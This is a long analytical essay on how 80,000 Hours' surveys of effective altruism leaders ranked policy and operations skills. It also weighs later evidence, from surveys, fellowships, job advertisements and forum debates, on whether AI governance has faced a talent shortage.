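80,000 Hours began its 2018 report by saying that the results "help to inform our recommendations about the highest impact career paths available". It put links to vacancies and career advice before and after the findings. Below the monetary values placed on the five recruits, it linked to profiles where readers could check whether they would suit each job.

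In the report's conclusion, 80,000 Hours warned that the results, apart from the questions about charitable funds, were "much less decision-relevant" for people who never expected to work at the surveyed organisations. That would include most people who took up a policy career, because the jobs were mostly in government.

### How 80,000 Hours used the results

80,000 Hours told a reader that its write-up of the survey did not represent its overall view on any issue, and its list of priority paths is consistent with that. *These are the world's highest impact career paths* came out in September 2018, about three months after most leaders had filled in the survey and a few weeks before the results appeared. AI policy and strategy is first on the list and operations management is fifth. 80,000 Hours did not mention the surveys in the summary it posted on the movement's forum. It told readers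 to choose two to four pressing problems, identify the main bottlenecks in each, find careers that relieve them, and then consider their fit and estimate the impact of their best options.

The surveys could have helped 80,000 Hours identify bottlenecks, but it did not simply copy its priority paths from the skills table. Grant-making, expertise on China and quantitative trading are priority paths, but none was among the 23 skills in the survey. Research on biological risks is also a priority path, although only three leaders had picked biologists when asked about EA as a whole. Management received 17 selections but has no path of its own.

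The argument for AI policy also rested on the interviews behind the January 2019 guide *Working in US AI policy*, which 80,000 Hours summarises in *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*. In the version revised in July 2023, the guide's section on the government's shortage of AI skills relies on conversations with senior staff and remarks at conferences, and does not mention the leaders' survey. 80,000 Hours did cite the survey in its November 2018 article on misconceptions, as evidence that policy roles were highly valued.

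So the skills table probably played only a small part in 80,000 Hours' own ranking of careers. It may have influenced readers more, who saw policy experts at the top of a column in an article about careers. One reader warned in the comments that if the answers mostly reflected jobs at EA organisations, it might be "outright dangerous" to imply that they should guide individual decisions.

### From a count to a career

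A reader who wants to get from the skills table to a choice of career has to accept five claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. Many leaders think EA needs more policy experts.
2. Policy experts are scarce.
3. One more policy expert would do a lot of good.
4. Becoming a policy expert would do more good than other careers.
5. It is the best choice for this particular reader.

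The surveys are good evidence that many of the leaders thought policy experts were needed. They cannot show that such experts were scarce, because they did not measure how many suitable people were available. 80,000 Hours suspected that most skills at the bottom of the table ranked low because the community already had plenty of people with them, and it attributed the philosophers' last place to a glut of philosophy graduates. These explanations are believable, but a year earlier 80,000 Hours had given two other reasons for low scores: some organisations had recently filled the relevant posts, and many had made marketing a lower priority. High scores are just as ambiguous. Leaders might have picked policy because hardly anyone could do the work, or because they wanted a very large number of people doing it.

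A count of mentions measures how many leaders agree that a skill is needed, not how much more of it they think is needed. Suppose that 23 of 37 leaders each want ten more policy experts and no more founders, while the other 14 each want 100 more founders and no more policy experts. Policy expertise would get more mentions, 23 to 14, but the leaders would want, on average, about six more policy experts and 38 more founders.

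In its article on US AI policy, 80,000 Hours estimated the size of the need directly. It thought the government should have at least 20 senior people who understood advanced AI, and guessed that a typical entrant had about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role. That gives

$$\frac{20}{0.10} = 200$$

people who could usefully start on the path. Both inputs are guesses, but a reader can dispute them, and the result gives some idea of when enough people have joined. 80,000 Hours added that such targets ignore what those people could do elsewhere, and that each extra person would become less useful as more entered the field.

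How much good one more person would do also depends on how much influence the job offers and what that person would do differently. The surveys' only direct evidence was the prices of the five recruits, which were given on the assumption that the recruit could already get the job. 80,000 Hours expected the median person in US AI policy to have little social impact, and recommended the career because of a small chance of a very large impact. It also wrote that it did not know how far concern about the long-term effects of AI would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official. The movement wanted policy experts who shared its aims, but recruiting them would achieve little if they made much the same decisions as other capable officials.

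Comparing policy with other careers takes even more information. The survey option "government and policy experts" covered jobs that 80,000 Hours itself ranked differently. It advised readers to generally prefer a policy job at a leading AI company, if they could get one, to a similarly senior post in Washington. Leaders would have chosen the same survey option whether they agreed with this advice or thought the opposite.

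The surveys also did not account for the reader's abilities and circumstances, which might rule out the job altogether. Even at the surveyed organisations, a skill from the table might not have been what got someone hired. When 80,000 Hours asked what most often decided between candidates, leaders mostly named general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement. 80,000 Hours was surprised by how little they cared about specific skills. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research* describes a job seeker who had heard about "talent gaps" and concluded that, as a generally capable person, they would get a job at an EA organisation fairly easily.

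### Haste, options and influence

80,000 Hours acknowledged that leaders often answered quickly, though some answers reflected years of thought. The tables gave both kinds equal weight. Someone with a minute to choose six skills from a list of 23 will tend to pick the ones that come to mind most easily, which may be the ones people have been talking about. Respondents who answer quickly are therefore more likely to repeat the movement's current opinion.

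The choice of options also affected the counts. The list changed again after 2018, gaining one option about personal background and another about knowledge and enthusiasm. Some options overlapped. In a comment to 80,000 Hours, a reader called ColinBested objected that "operations" was too broad a term. 80,000 Hours used it for work that included management, budgeting, hiring, running offices and assisting executives, but the form had separate options for management and for "administrators / assistants / office managers". A leader who needed an executive assistant could reasonably have ticked the administrators' box, the operations box, or both.

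80,000 Hours warned that the previous year's results might have influenced the prices leaders put on recent hires. It also noted, in the prices' favour, that similar figures had been "widely discussed and largely accepted" since then. That acceptance would be reassuring if people had checked the figures independently, but if they had merely got used to them, the next set of high answers would be less informative.

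80,000 Hours advised the movement on careers, helped write the survey questions and supplied three respondents a year. Policy came first in 2017 and 2018, but by so little that it would have come second without those three respondents if they all picked it and none picked the runner-up. The published results don't show how they voted.

80,000 Hours' influence on other respondents is harder to measure but may have been greater. In 2017, people at the Leaders Forum said that the movement's main bottleneck was turning moderately involved people into dedicated ones and then making them more effective. 80,000 Hours agreed and redirected its material towards these stages. A year later the answers were almost identical. The leaders may have been right both times, but by 2018 the survey and 80,000 Hours' advice were no longer independent sources.

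80,000 Hours also relied on the community's opinions when it judged its own success. Griffes (2019), in *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*, quotes a passage about the career changes that 80,000 Hours hoped to bring about. To support its estimate of their value, 80,000 Hours cited how much donors and researchers in the community thought it was worth to get someone into such a position one to three years sooner. People in the same community could thus influence both the advice and the assessment of its results. It was reasonable to consult them, since few others had thought about the question, but their approval was not an independent test.

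### The case of operations

Operations rose and fell in the surveys within two years:

| Selections | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, EA as a whole | 13 | 21 | about 9 |
| Operations, own organisation | 10 | 20 | about 16 |
| Policy, EA as a whole | 23 | 23 | about 22 |

The 2019 figures are again reconstructed. CEA reported that operations received 16 fewer selections across the two questions in 2019 than in 2018, after correcting for sample size. The correction barely changed the 2018 total of 41, so the 2019 total was about 25. About 16 of these were for respondents' own organisations, which leaves about nine for EA as a whole.

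In its 2017 report, 80,000 Hours drew attention to operations even though the skill ranked only in the middle of the table. It thought people undervalued the work because it was unglamorous, and promised to write more about it. Some leaders felt the need strongly, and one wrote, "We desperately need top-notch operations people."

80,000 Hours had kept its promise by the time most leaders answered the next survey, in June 2018. In *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, Todd and Duda (2018) argued that operations management was among the highest-impact roles in the movement. In June, 80,000 Hours released a podcast episode, *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission*, which partly discussed what the article had got wrong. In the survey, operations rose to second place for EA as a whole and joint first for respondents' own organisations.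 80,000 Hours described this high demand as "consistent with" its article.

The rise in selections of operations was consistent with a real need, but also with the article having persuaded the leaders. The three respondents from 80,000 Hours could have added at most three of the eight selections that operations gained for EA as a whole. There is some evidence of a real need, because selections of operations for respondents' own organisations doubled while total selections on that question rose by only 13%. Leaders knew whether their own offices were short of staff, so it's unlikely that they were only repeating what they had read, although the article may have led some to use the word "operations" for needs they had previously called something else.

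The fall in 2019 was by far the largest for any skill; the next largest was six. CEA suggested that the movement might have begun to close the gap. But three-quarters of the drop came from the question about EA as a whole, and leaders reported nearly as much need in their own organisations as before. CEA noticed that more leaders now saw a need in their own organisations than in the wider movement, and wondered whether they were overestimating how much the gap had narrowed elsewhere. With so few respondents, chance could also explain part of the change in either direction.

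EA Norway, the movement's Norwegian organisation, began researching the operations bottleneck in autumn 2018 and planned a training camp. In *An update on Operations Camp 2019*, Chung, Evjen and Ljønes (2019) write that EA Norway won a grant in March 2019, then paused in April to do more research after receiving feedback. Evjen and Ljønes later explained that they had dropped the camp because recruitment turned out not to be one of EA organisations' main bottlenecks.

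Nathan wrote *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* (2021) after a year of operations work at EA organisations. He thought people had stopped discussing operations careers partly because employers had successfully hired from outside the community. The supply of candidates became much larger when employers relaxed the old condition that recruits should have an effective altruist mindset. Nathan thought the need remained, and that qualified people who shared the movement's values were still in short supply. But there were only a few openings a year, and he strongly advised applicants to have other options.

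The operations figures are a reason for caution about policy's first place on the community-wide question. The number of leaders who thought the movement needed operations staff rose by more than half and then fell by more than half, but we can compare these changes with what the leaders reported about their own organisations. We can't check policy's ranking in the same way, because hardly any of the organisations employed policy experts. Policy may have stayed first for three years because the need was real and lasting, or because the leaders had no policy vacancies of their own that might have led them to reconsider.

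### Spending five years on retraining

Someone who read the 2018 results and then spent five years retraining would have started work in 2023, just as the five-year period covered by the question ended. The leaders' predictions covered only the years of retraining, so this person would have had to assume that the needs would continue afterwards.

The leaders' other answers suggest that they put a low value on people who would arrive so late. If one good hire now is worth two who arrive in two years, as the median respondent thought in 2018, the value of a person who arrives in five years, relative to one who arrives now, is

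$$2^{-5/2} \approx 0.18$$

A recruit worth $1 million now would be worth about $180,000 on this basis. 80,000 Hours said the question had confused some respondents, but anyone who used the leaders' valuations to justify a long period of training should have noticed how strongly the same leaders preferred to have recruits sooner.

The movement's needs had also changed quickly before. In a conversation published by Koehler and colleagues in 2020, Benjamin Todd recalled that money had been the main constraint around 2012, and that later funders had money but the movement lacked capable people in general. By 2020 he thought the main constraints were specific skills and organisations' capacity to select, train and manage people. New graduates without special skills might find it harder to get a job than in 2016. A student who started a degree during the general shortage of people could have graduated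 after it ended.

Policy needs may change more slowly than operations needs. An organisation can hire an experienced office manager within months, but nobody can become a senior official that quickly, so a real shortage of people with policy experience could last for years. The long training could also lead too many people to prepare for policy work, because readers of the same ranking get the same advice at the same time and may not discover how many others followed it until they all apply for jobs.

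Some skills may also be hard to acquire at any age. While planning its camp, EA Norway asked whether the most important operations skills were mainly innate or could be taught. Evjen considered this question fundamental because the answer determined whether to train people or look for those who already had the skills. 80,000 Hours' list of skills, compiled from interviews, included an "optimisation mindset" and the ability to think in systems. If such traits are mostly fixed, a shortage of people who have them is a poor reason for anyone else to retrain.

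People can reduce the risk by choosing training that would be useful even if the shortage disappeared. According to *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, most of the early steps towards AI policy also prepare people for other work, such as other areas of policy or operations, so people lose fairly little if they change direction later. A master's degree in public policy or a year on a politician's staff keeps more options open than five years spent preparing for one post.

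### Two readers of the same table

Two hypothetical readers of the 2018 survey each have 30 years left to work. One is an American lawyer with ten years' experience on congressional committees, who could be ready for a job in AI policy after a year of study. The other is a software engineer with no policy experience, who would need five years.

Let $A$ be the good that a reader does each year in their present career, including donations, and $M$ the good they would do each year in an AI policy job, beyond what the person hired instead would have done. The reader spends $t$ of the remaining $T$ years preparing and does no good during that time. There is then a probability $p$ of getting the job, and a reader who fails returns to the old career. Switching is better than staying if

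$$(T-t)\,[\,pM + (1-p)A\,] > TA$$

which is the same as

$$p > \frac{t}{T-t} \times \frac{A}{M-A}$$

Suppose that the policy job would do three times as much good as either reader's present career, so $M = 3A$. The lawyer should switch if the chance of getting the job is above

$$\frac{1}{29} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 1.7\%$$

but the engineer needs a chance above

$$\frac{5}{25} \times \frac{1}{2} = 10\%$$

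The lawyer would very probably meet the lower threshold. The engineer's threshold equals the probability that 80,000 Hours guessed a typical entrant had of reaching a senior role, so for an average entrant the two options would be about equally good. If the shortage eased during the five years of training and the job became worth only twice the engineer's present career, the threshold would double to 20%.

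The engineer might do better with a lower-ranked skill, such as technical AI expertise. If two years of study were enough for an equally valuable technical job, the threshold would fall to about 4%. The engineer's existing skills would then matter far more than policy's four-vote lead.

These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out money, family and the possibility that a failed attempt damages the old career. It also leaves out differences in fit, which could decide the choice. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, most federal jobs require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or travel there regularly, and political and relationship-building skills matter as much as subject expertise. For an engineer without citizenship, $p$ might be close to zero for many of these jobs. Someone who has worked on congressional committees would already know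 whether they could tolerate the bureaucracy.

The skills table was therefore most useful to people who already had policy experience. One of them was LHarrison, the mid-career reader who had asked 80,000 Hours about the gap between the two policy counts and was looking at ways to give effectively. The survey gave LHarrison a good reason to find out whether a move within government could do more good than donations. This would take a few conversations with officials, without having to start training from scratch.

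### What can be said for the ranking

People have to choose careers with incomplete information, and the opinions of 37 well-connected people, many of whom had thought for years about what the movement lacked, were better than nothing. In a 2017 discussion of causes, 80,000 Hours argued that the group included many of the movement's best-informed members, and that people usually change their minds too little in response to others' views. A reader who had never considered policy could sensibly treat the result as a reason to look into it.

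Some of the leaders could also help make their predictions come true. If Open Philanthropy's staff thought the movement needed more policy experts, they were more likely to fund training, research posts and new organisations for them. Readers might therefore have learned something about future opportunities from the answers, even where the leaders misjudged the number of existing vacancies.

80,000 Hours also included its caveats in the reports and told readers that they should sometimes adjust their views only slightly. It deserves credit for these warnings, but they do not make the ranking more reliable, and a reader could easily remember that policy ranked first and forget the qualifications.

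In both reports, 80,000 Hours wrote that it was hard to know how to get better data on the value of recent hires. That value is difficult to measure, but better evidence on policy careers was easier to find, and 80,000 Hours gathered some by interviewing officials for its January 2019 guide. In its 2018 report, it also said it expected to replace the next survey with new questions, or with long interviews in which a few people could discuss their answers until they reached a settled view, but in the 2019 survey it asked leaders the same skills question again.

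## Has later evidence borne out the shortage of AI governance people?

Leaders' predictions in the 2018 survey covered the five years to 2023. By then, people hiring for AI governance had begun to describe the kinds of candidates they could not find, and later surveys had better questions. Some records also show how many people applied for particular positions. But most of the new evidence is opinion, and the records are most limited for government and policy employers, where the leaders had apparently thought the need was greatest.

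### What leaders said in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, the successor to the Leaders Forum, asked AI safety specialists which groups their field should try harder to reach. Justen, Base and Li sent the survey to 54 experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Nineteen replied, of whom eight worked only on governance, eight only on technical problems, and three on both.

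Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. The governance specialists ranked current policymakers second and public policy graduate students joint third, while the technical specialists ranked policymakers joint third. So both groups wanted more people from government and were thinking of AI, whereas the people who picked "government and policy experts" in 2017–2019 may not have been.

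Still, the organisers asked about outreach, not which jobs stayed empty, and told respondents to allow for how hard each group was to reach. One reader asked whether these organisations expected to hire, say, ten information security experts between them, or thought the work was important and hoped somebody else would fund it. Someone considering a risky career change would need to know which. The organisers described the results as the views of experts whom experienced CEA staff knew well.

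In a separate survey of the forum's guests, 41 of 45 people replied. It dealt mainly with causes and the movement's direction, and one guest worried that AI safety had too few openings for the people broad outreach would attract. In an anonymous supplement, 23 guests rated how much their organisation deferred to Open Philanthropy in setting priorities. The average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.1 for CEA. If many organisations take their priorities partly from one funder, agreement among their leaders is weaker evidence than it would be if they had set those priorities independently.

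For the 2024 forum, Rethink Priorities changed the skills question. The 25 respondents rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with each skill across the movement over the next five years, from 1 (very low value) to 7 (very high value). This removed the main fault of the old form, which counted a respondent's sixth choice as much as the first. Leadership and strategy had the highest average, 6.8. Respondents also rated government and policy expertise highly, along with management and media experience, while philosophical training scored 3.0. They disagreed considerably about most skills, but less about leadership, policy and operations.

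Policy had therefore stayed in the leading group, with a better rating scale and partly different respondents. But the ratings measured value rather than scarcity, and the policy option still did not mention AI. The same respondents thought about 27% of the movement's resources should go to AI, 16% to global health and 15% to farm animals, so some of them could have been thinking of aid budgets or animal welfare law when they rated policy.

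The guest list was also unusual. The organisers had chosen people with a particular focus on EA's brand and funding decisions, and invited some because they worked in communications or fundraising. Rethink Priorities and CEA also sent a shorter version of the survey to about 100 other organisations, but only seven replied. Most of the seven wanted no more than basic knowledge of effective altruism from either junior or senior staff. By contrast, the advice in 2015 was to add "with an effective altruist mindset" to every skill on the list, but seven replies are too few to show that employers in general had changed their minds.

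The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* came out in January 2025. Weronika Zurek still cited that survey in April 2026, when gathering the public evidence on hiring for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026).

### A new price for a hire

The 2024 survey also replaced the question that had produced valuations in the millions. Respondents were instead asked how much money would make an employer indifferent between their first and second choices for a typical post, and how much would make them indifferent to leaving the post empty. They were also asked what the movement should accept in place of a new member with the same potential as a typical hire.

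| Mean answer, 2024 | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice over second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Post filled over post empty | $272,222 | $1.45m |
| Similar person joins the movement | $2.04m | $7.31m |

The old question was about losing a colleague for three years and did not account for a replacement. The new one does, by comparing the first-choice candidate with the runner-up, who would otherwise have done the job. It also makes the comparison at the time of hiring, before the employer has spent months training anyone. The new figures are much lower than the old means, but the wording changed so much that the drop cannot show whether good staff had become easier to find.

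Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of a hire's value that the employer would lose by taking the runner-up:

$$\frac{88{,}737}{272{,}222} \approx 0.33 \qquad\qquad \frac{455{,}278}{1{,}450{,}000} \approx 0.31$$

By these averages, the runner-up provides about two-thirds of the value the first choice provides. One commenter on Siobhan Ball's 2025 forum post, *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, thought even this difference was implausibly large. Taken literally, it means an employer would be equally happy with the first choice for about two-thirds of the week or the second choice full-time, at the same salary.

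The same reader doubted that employers could identify their best candidate so reliably. Two equally able students typically score about 40 points apart by chance on a section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam scored from 200 to 800, and few employers have a test as carefully designed. If running the same hiring round five times would produce three or four different winners, the winner of any one round is unlikely to be far ahead of the other candidates.

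Rethink Priorities also found that the median junior runner-up was valued at $95,000 more than an empty post. It thought this might be close to the full cost of a hire, including managers' time and other overheads. An employer could therefore regard a runner-up as good and still have reason not to create a second post. For senior staff, the runner-up was valued on average at nearly $1 million more than an empty post, so the second choice was well worth hiring.

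A commenter called Vasco objected to the $7.31 million value placed on someone joining the movement. He divided it by the extra value of hiring the first choice for a senior job instead of the second choice, which gives about 16 jobs, or 160 years of work at ten years a job. David Moss of Rethink Priorities answered that the right comparison was between hiring the first choice and leaving the post empty. That gives about five, a believable number of later jobs. Vasco replied that, apart from a few senior roles, the usual alternative was a less qualified candidate.

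For AI governance, Vasco's comparison fits an entry-level post with many good applicants, while Moss's fits a government job for which nobody else would know anything about advanced AI. The survey did not ask about policy hires separately. Attendees had only 30 minutes for the whole questionnaire, and two who commented on the results said they had felt rushed. Individual valuations spanned two to three orders of magnitude.

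### What employers said they lacked

In 2023 Sam Clarke interviewed a small number of people hiring for AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. Zurek called the interviews by far the most comprehensive public source on the subject, but warned that the findings might be out of date. The interviews also come closer to directly checking the 2018 predictions than any of the leaders' surveys do.

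Every employer wanted people who could do what Clarke called policy development, or working out concrete proposals for what governments or AI companies should do. Demand was high because chances to put useful policies into practice had become more common. Supply was limited because few people can both judge whether a broad policy, such as an agreement to limit the spread of dangerous AI, would do more good than harm and work out what a particular official or agency would have to do to implement it.

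Employers' other needs varied. GovAI wanted researchers who could pursue an agenda with little supervision. Rethink Priorities was hiring for work on computing power, AI companies, China and American regulation. It had just found a research manager, the lack of which had held back its growth. Think tanks and AI companies also wanted people who could build agreement among the parties to a decision.

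Some of the scarcest people were technical researchers who could work on poorly defined questions, such as how good decentralised AI training will get. Such work is close to the disentanglement research that 80,000 Hours had listed among the field's needs in 2018.

Some employers thought junior researchers spent too much effort learning who was doing what in AI governance, and too little on writing or learning how policymaking works in practice.

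The leaders surveyed in 2018 seem to have been right that policy skills would be in demand five years later. But some of that demand came from research organisations inside the movement, and few respondents in 2018 had expected their own organisations to need policy experts. Clarke also warned that an employer's interest in a kind of person did not mean it would soon have a vacancy.

The need has since shifted further towards experience. Zurek cites newer, unpublished data that suggest a need for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators.

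In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. For governance roles, the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how Congress differed from the executive branch. Employers thought people learned this mostly by working in government, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks.

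Only a few of those interviews concerned governance. MATS also has an interest in finding that the field needs training programmes, though the complaint that standalone policy projects teach too little reflects poorly on such programmes. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in MATS's previous report, from 2024, Teichman replied that MATS had not expressly done so, but he had the impression that the report's broad picture had held up.

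Not everyone values political experience so highly. Critics have complained that AI governance grant-makers have done little advocacy themselves. One such grant-maker told Zurek that advocacy experience was worth less than outsiders supposed, because results in policy come slowly and are hard to trace. Even veterans often cannot tell which of their actions helped, and they disagree strongly about it. Zurek points out that the grant-maker had entered the profession early. If the grant-maker is right, experience may still teach people how an agency works without making them much better at choosing what to ask of it.

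Demand that depends on politics can also change quickly. The 2023 US executive order on AI came with requirements for agencies to recruit chief AI officers, but it is no longer in force. Someone who trained for the jobs available in 2023 may have found different ones by 2026.

### Applicants and places

Zurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI governance and policy work within the community concerned with catastrophic risk. Zurek's best guess was that the number of people completing one each year is in the mid-hundreds. Probably no more than a few dozen people worldwide were employed in the governance of advanced AI in 2017, so the fellowships now train many times that number every year. Technical research programmes are much larger, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows due to finish in 2026.

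Most of the governance fellowships received plenty of applications, yet at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. Zurek thought this might mean that too few applicants met the basic requirements. It could also mean that selectors were too strict or made mistakes, which Zurek thought likely when a small team has to read thousands of applications.

Pivotal, a research fellowship whose alumni have gone on to GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. It grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, so if its acceptance rate stayed the same, applications more than doubled. But Pivotal also takes technical researchers, so the rate for governance applicants may be different.

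Low acceptance rates exaggerate the competition when the same people apply everywhere. Someone who applied to ten programmes, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have a fair chance of getting into at least one:

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

A few strong candidates receive several offers while others receive none, so the chances are not independent and the figure is too high for most applicants. Nobody has published how many different people submitted these applications, though that number would be far more useful than any single programme's acceptance rate.

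GovAI has widened its training beyond research. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* invited both early-career applicants and experienced policy professionals to carry out a three-month research project. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* was for people interested in other work, and welcomed experience in communications, advocacy, operations or fundraising. Leaders who wanted "government and policy experts" in 2018 may have had some of these jobs in mind, but the surveys listed them all as one skill.

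The fellowships lead to a job market with few openings for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while about 32 (46%) had an explicitly senior title. The snapshot covers only jobs advertised by a few organisations on one day and is not specific to governance, but four openings are still very few for the hundreds of people who finish fellowships each year.

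It is harder to tell whether the field as a whole has room for those people. Zurek found no good estimate of its size more recent than Benjamin Todd's from 2023, and reported that there was "close to zero information" in public about hiring needs at policy and governance organisations.

### Four million job advertisements

Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025), in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, examined a much larger set of records from the general labour market: 4,457,851 American advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. They used 72 keywords to find AI jobs, then searched those advertisements for 58 governance terms and 30 ethics terms. The governance terms appeared in 367,439 advertisements, or 8%. Since the early 2020s, employers have posted more than 100,000 advertisements a year that ask for AI ethics or governance skills.

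Demand for ethics and governance skills in AI jobs also grew. The share of AI job advertisements listing these skills rose from around 6% in 2018 to around 10% in 2023. The total number of AI advertisements nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, then fell almost to its 2018 level in 2023, so the number listing these skills was roughly two-thirds higher in 2023 than in 2018.

To find out what these employers wanted, the study compared how common a skill was in governance advertisements with how common it was in all advertisements. The measure, called a location quotient, is

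$$LQ = \frac{k/n}{P/N}$$

Here the skill appears in $k$ of the $n$ governance advertisements and in $P$ of the $N$ advertisements for all jobs. A skill that appears in 20% of governance advertisements and 4% of all advertisements has a quotient of 5. Policy analysis scored above 1, but so did risk management, legal compliance, financial regulation and project management.

That list shows why the study cannot settle whether the leaders were right. The keywords included "compliance" and "oversight", so a bank that wanted a data scientist with some knowledge of privacy law could count as an employer of AI governance skills. Finance and insurance had the highest share, with governance terms in 0.83% of all the industry's advertisements in 2023. As Wiese and colleagues acknowledge, the data do not fully separate specialists from people for whom governance is a small part of the job. (The paper's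 tables of leading occupations also give the same five percentages, in the same order, for ethics and for governance, which looks like a copying error.)

The study shows that a large market for related skills has developed outside the movement. Someone who trained in AI governance and failed to get a job at an EA organisation might well find work at a bank or a technology company, though that work might not reduce the risks that worried the leaders. Job advertisements also don't show whether employers struggled to fill the positions.

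### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Ball's post, published by July 2025, drew on about 25 job applications Ball had made since January. Every role had attracted hundreds of candidates, and one, at Open Philanthropy, more than 1,200. Ball concluded that the supply of candidates far exceeded demand and that the movement should stop calling itself "talent-constrained". Others had similar stories. One commenter, who had three doctorates and had co-founded the movement's Belgian organisation, had applied for almost 50 positions in two years without success.

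Another commenter guessed that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy had no chance, since people now send out applications automatically. That could still leave up to 400 serious candidates. The number of applicants also varies a lot between employers. A staff member at 80,000 Hours had run five hiring rounds there, each with 91 to 137 applicants.

One commenter agreed that there were plenty of people, and knew of tens or hundreds worth hiring as researchers, but found it much harder to hire anyone who could develop and carry out a strategy without close direction. The 2024 ratings fit this account, with leadership and management near the top and general research skills near the bottom. In 2019, the surveyed organisations' own greatest need had been generalist researchers.

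The most useful evidence in the exchange came from a charity that helps people find work in animal advocacy. Of the 3,000 jobs it published between 2021 and 2024, it classed about 380 as high-impact. Employers had to readvertise 18% of those, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Readvertising is a fair sign of an unfilled vacancy, which was Arrow's test for a labour shortage. But the charity used scarce skills as one of its criteria for classing a job as high-impact, so its definition accounts for part of the difference. Nobody in the discussion offered an equivalent figure for AI governance.

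Nick (2026) reopened the argument on 13 February in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asking why, if the problems were so urgent and the organisations had money, they did not hire more of the excellent applicants who still could not find jobs.

Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, answered the same day. He wrote that applicants with great credentials often did not fit the roles, which tended to require particular skills and a lot of background knowledge about EA or AI safety. He said organisations might also lack the managers to take on more people, even if more were needed to work on the problem. He added that many of the best jobs were outside EA organisations, and that 80,000 Hours mostly recommended those.

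Nick replied that any employer behaves this way when it can be choosy. He said that during the pandemic, when technology companies were desperate for staff, they hired people who did not quite fit and trained them. He also argued that if a lack of managers was the obstacle, funders should pay for managers and training. The comparison is a good one, though a policy group of ten cannot survive as many poor hires as a company with thousands of employees.

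Other readers were more concerned with honesty. One compared the movement to a restaurant that advertises a dish across the city and runs out after fifty customers. The advertisement may be accurate, but the people who crossed town for nothing will be annoyed, and many won't come back.

### Applicants, experienced people and funded posts

Much of this disagreement arises because "talent-constrained" can refer to a lack of applicants, of experienced people or of funded posts. A simple model shows how these interact. Suppose an organisation has enough money for $F$ junior posts, $S$ senior people who can each supervise $m$ juniors, and $A$ suitable applicants. The number of juniors it can usefully employ is

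$$J = \min(F,\; mS,\; A)$$

In an invented example of the situation Barnes and Teichman describe, an organisation has money for 30 posts, 200 suitable applicants, and five senior staff who can each supervise three people. It can hire only 15 of the applicants. Another 200 applicants wouldn't change that, and neither would another million dollars, unless the money attracted another supervisor. One more senior person would let it hire three more juniors. MATS itself uses a lot of supervision, with about 100 mentors for some 120 fellows in each cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

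Of the possible kinds of shortage, a general lack of applicants fits the records least well, at least for entry-level work in AI safety. The main exception is the fellowships that had unfilled places, and even those had many applicants.

The case for a shortage of experienced people is stronger, because employers, fellowship organisers and advertised vacancies all indicate one. Employers may have caused part of it themselves. Alex Parry, who had talked with many mid-career job seekers, argued in the February 2026 discussion that organisations asked for experienced managers but then preferred candidates with a couple of years in EA jobs. According to Zurek, employers can find committed juniors or experienced outsiders, but rarely anyone who is both experienced and committed. For government jobs, rules on citizenship, security clearance and location further limit who can be hired.

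Too little information is public to judge whether AI governance also lacks funded posts. Plenty of money is available, but it takes people to turn it into jobs. According to Zurek, only 30 to 60 grant-makers worldwide work on AI safety, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some grant-makers say they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they have no time to look into them. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money, and it does not fund certain kinds of project. A capable policy team could therefore fail to get started because no grant-maker had time to read its proposal, and its members would then look like surplus applicants.
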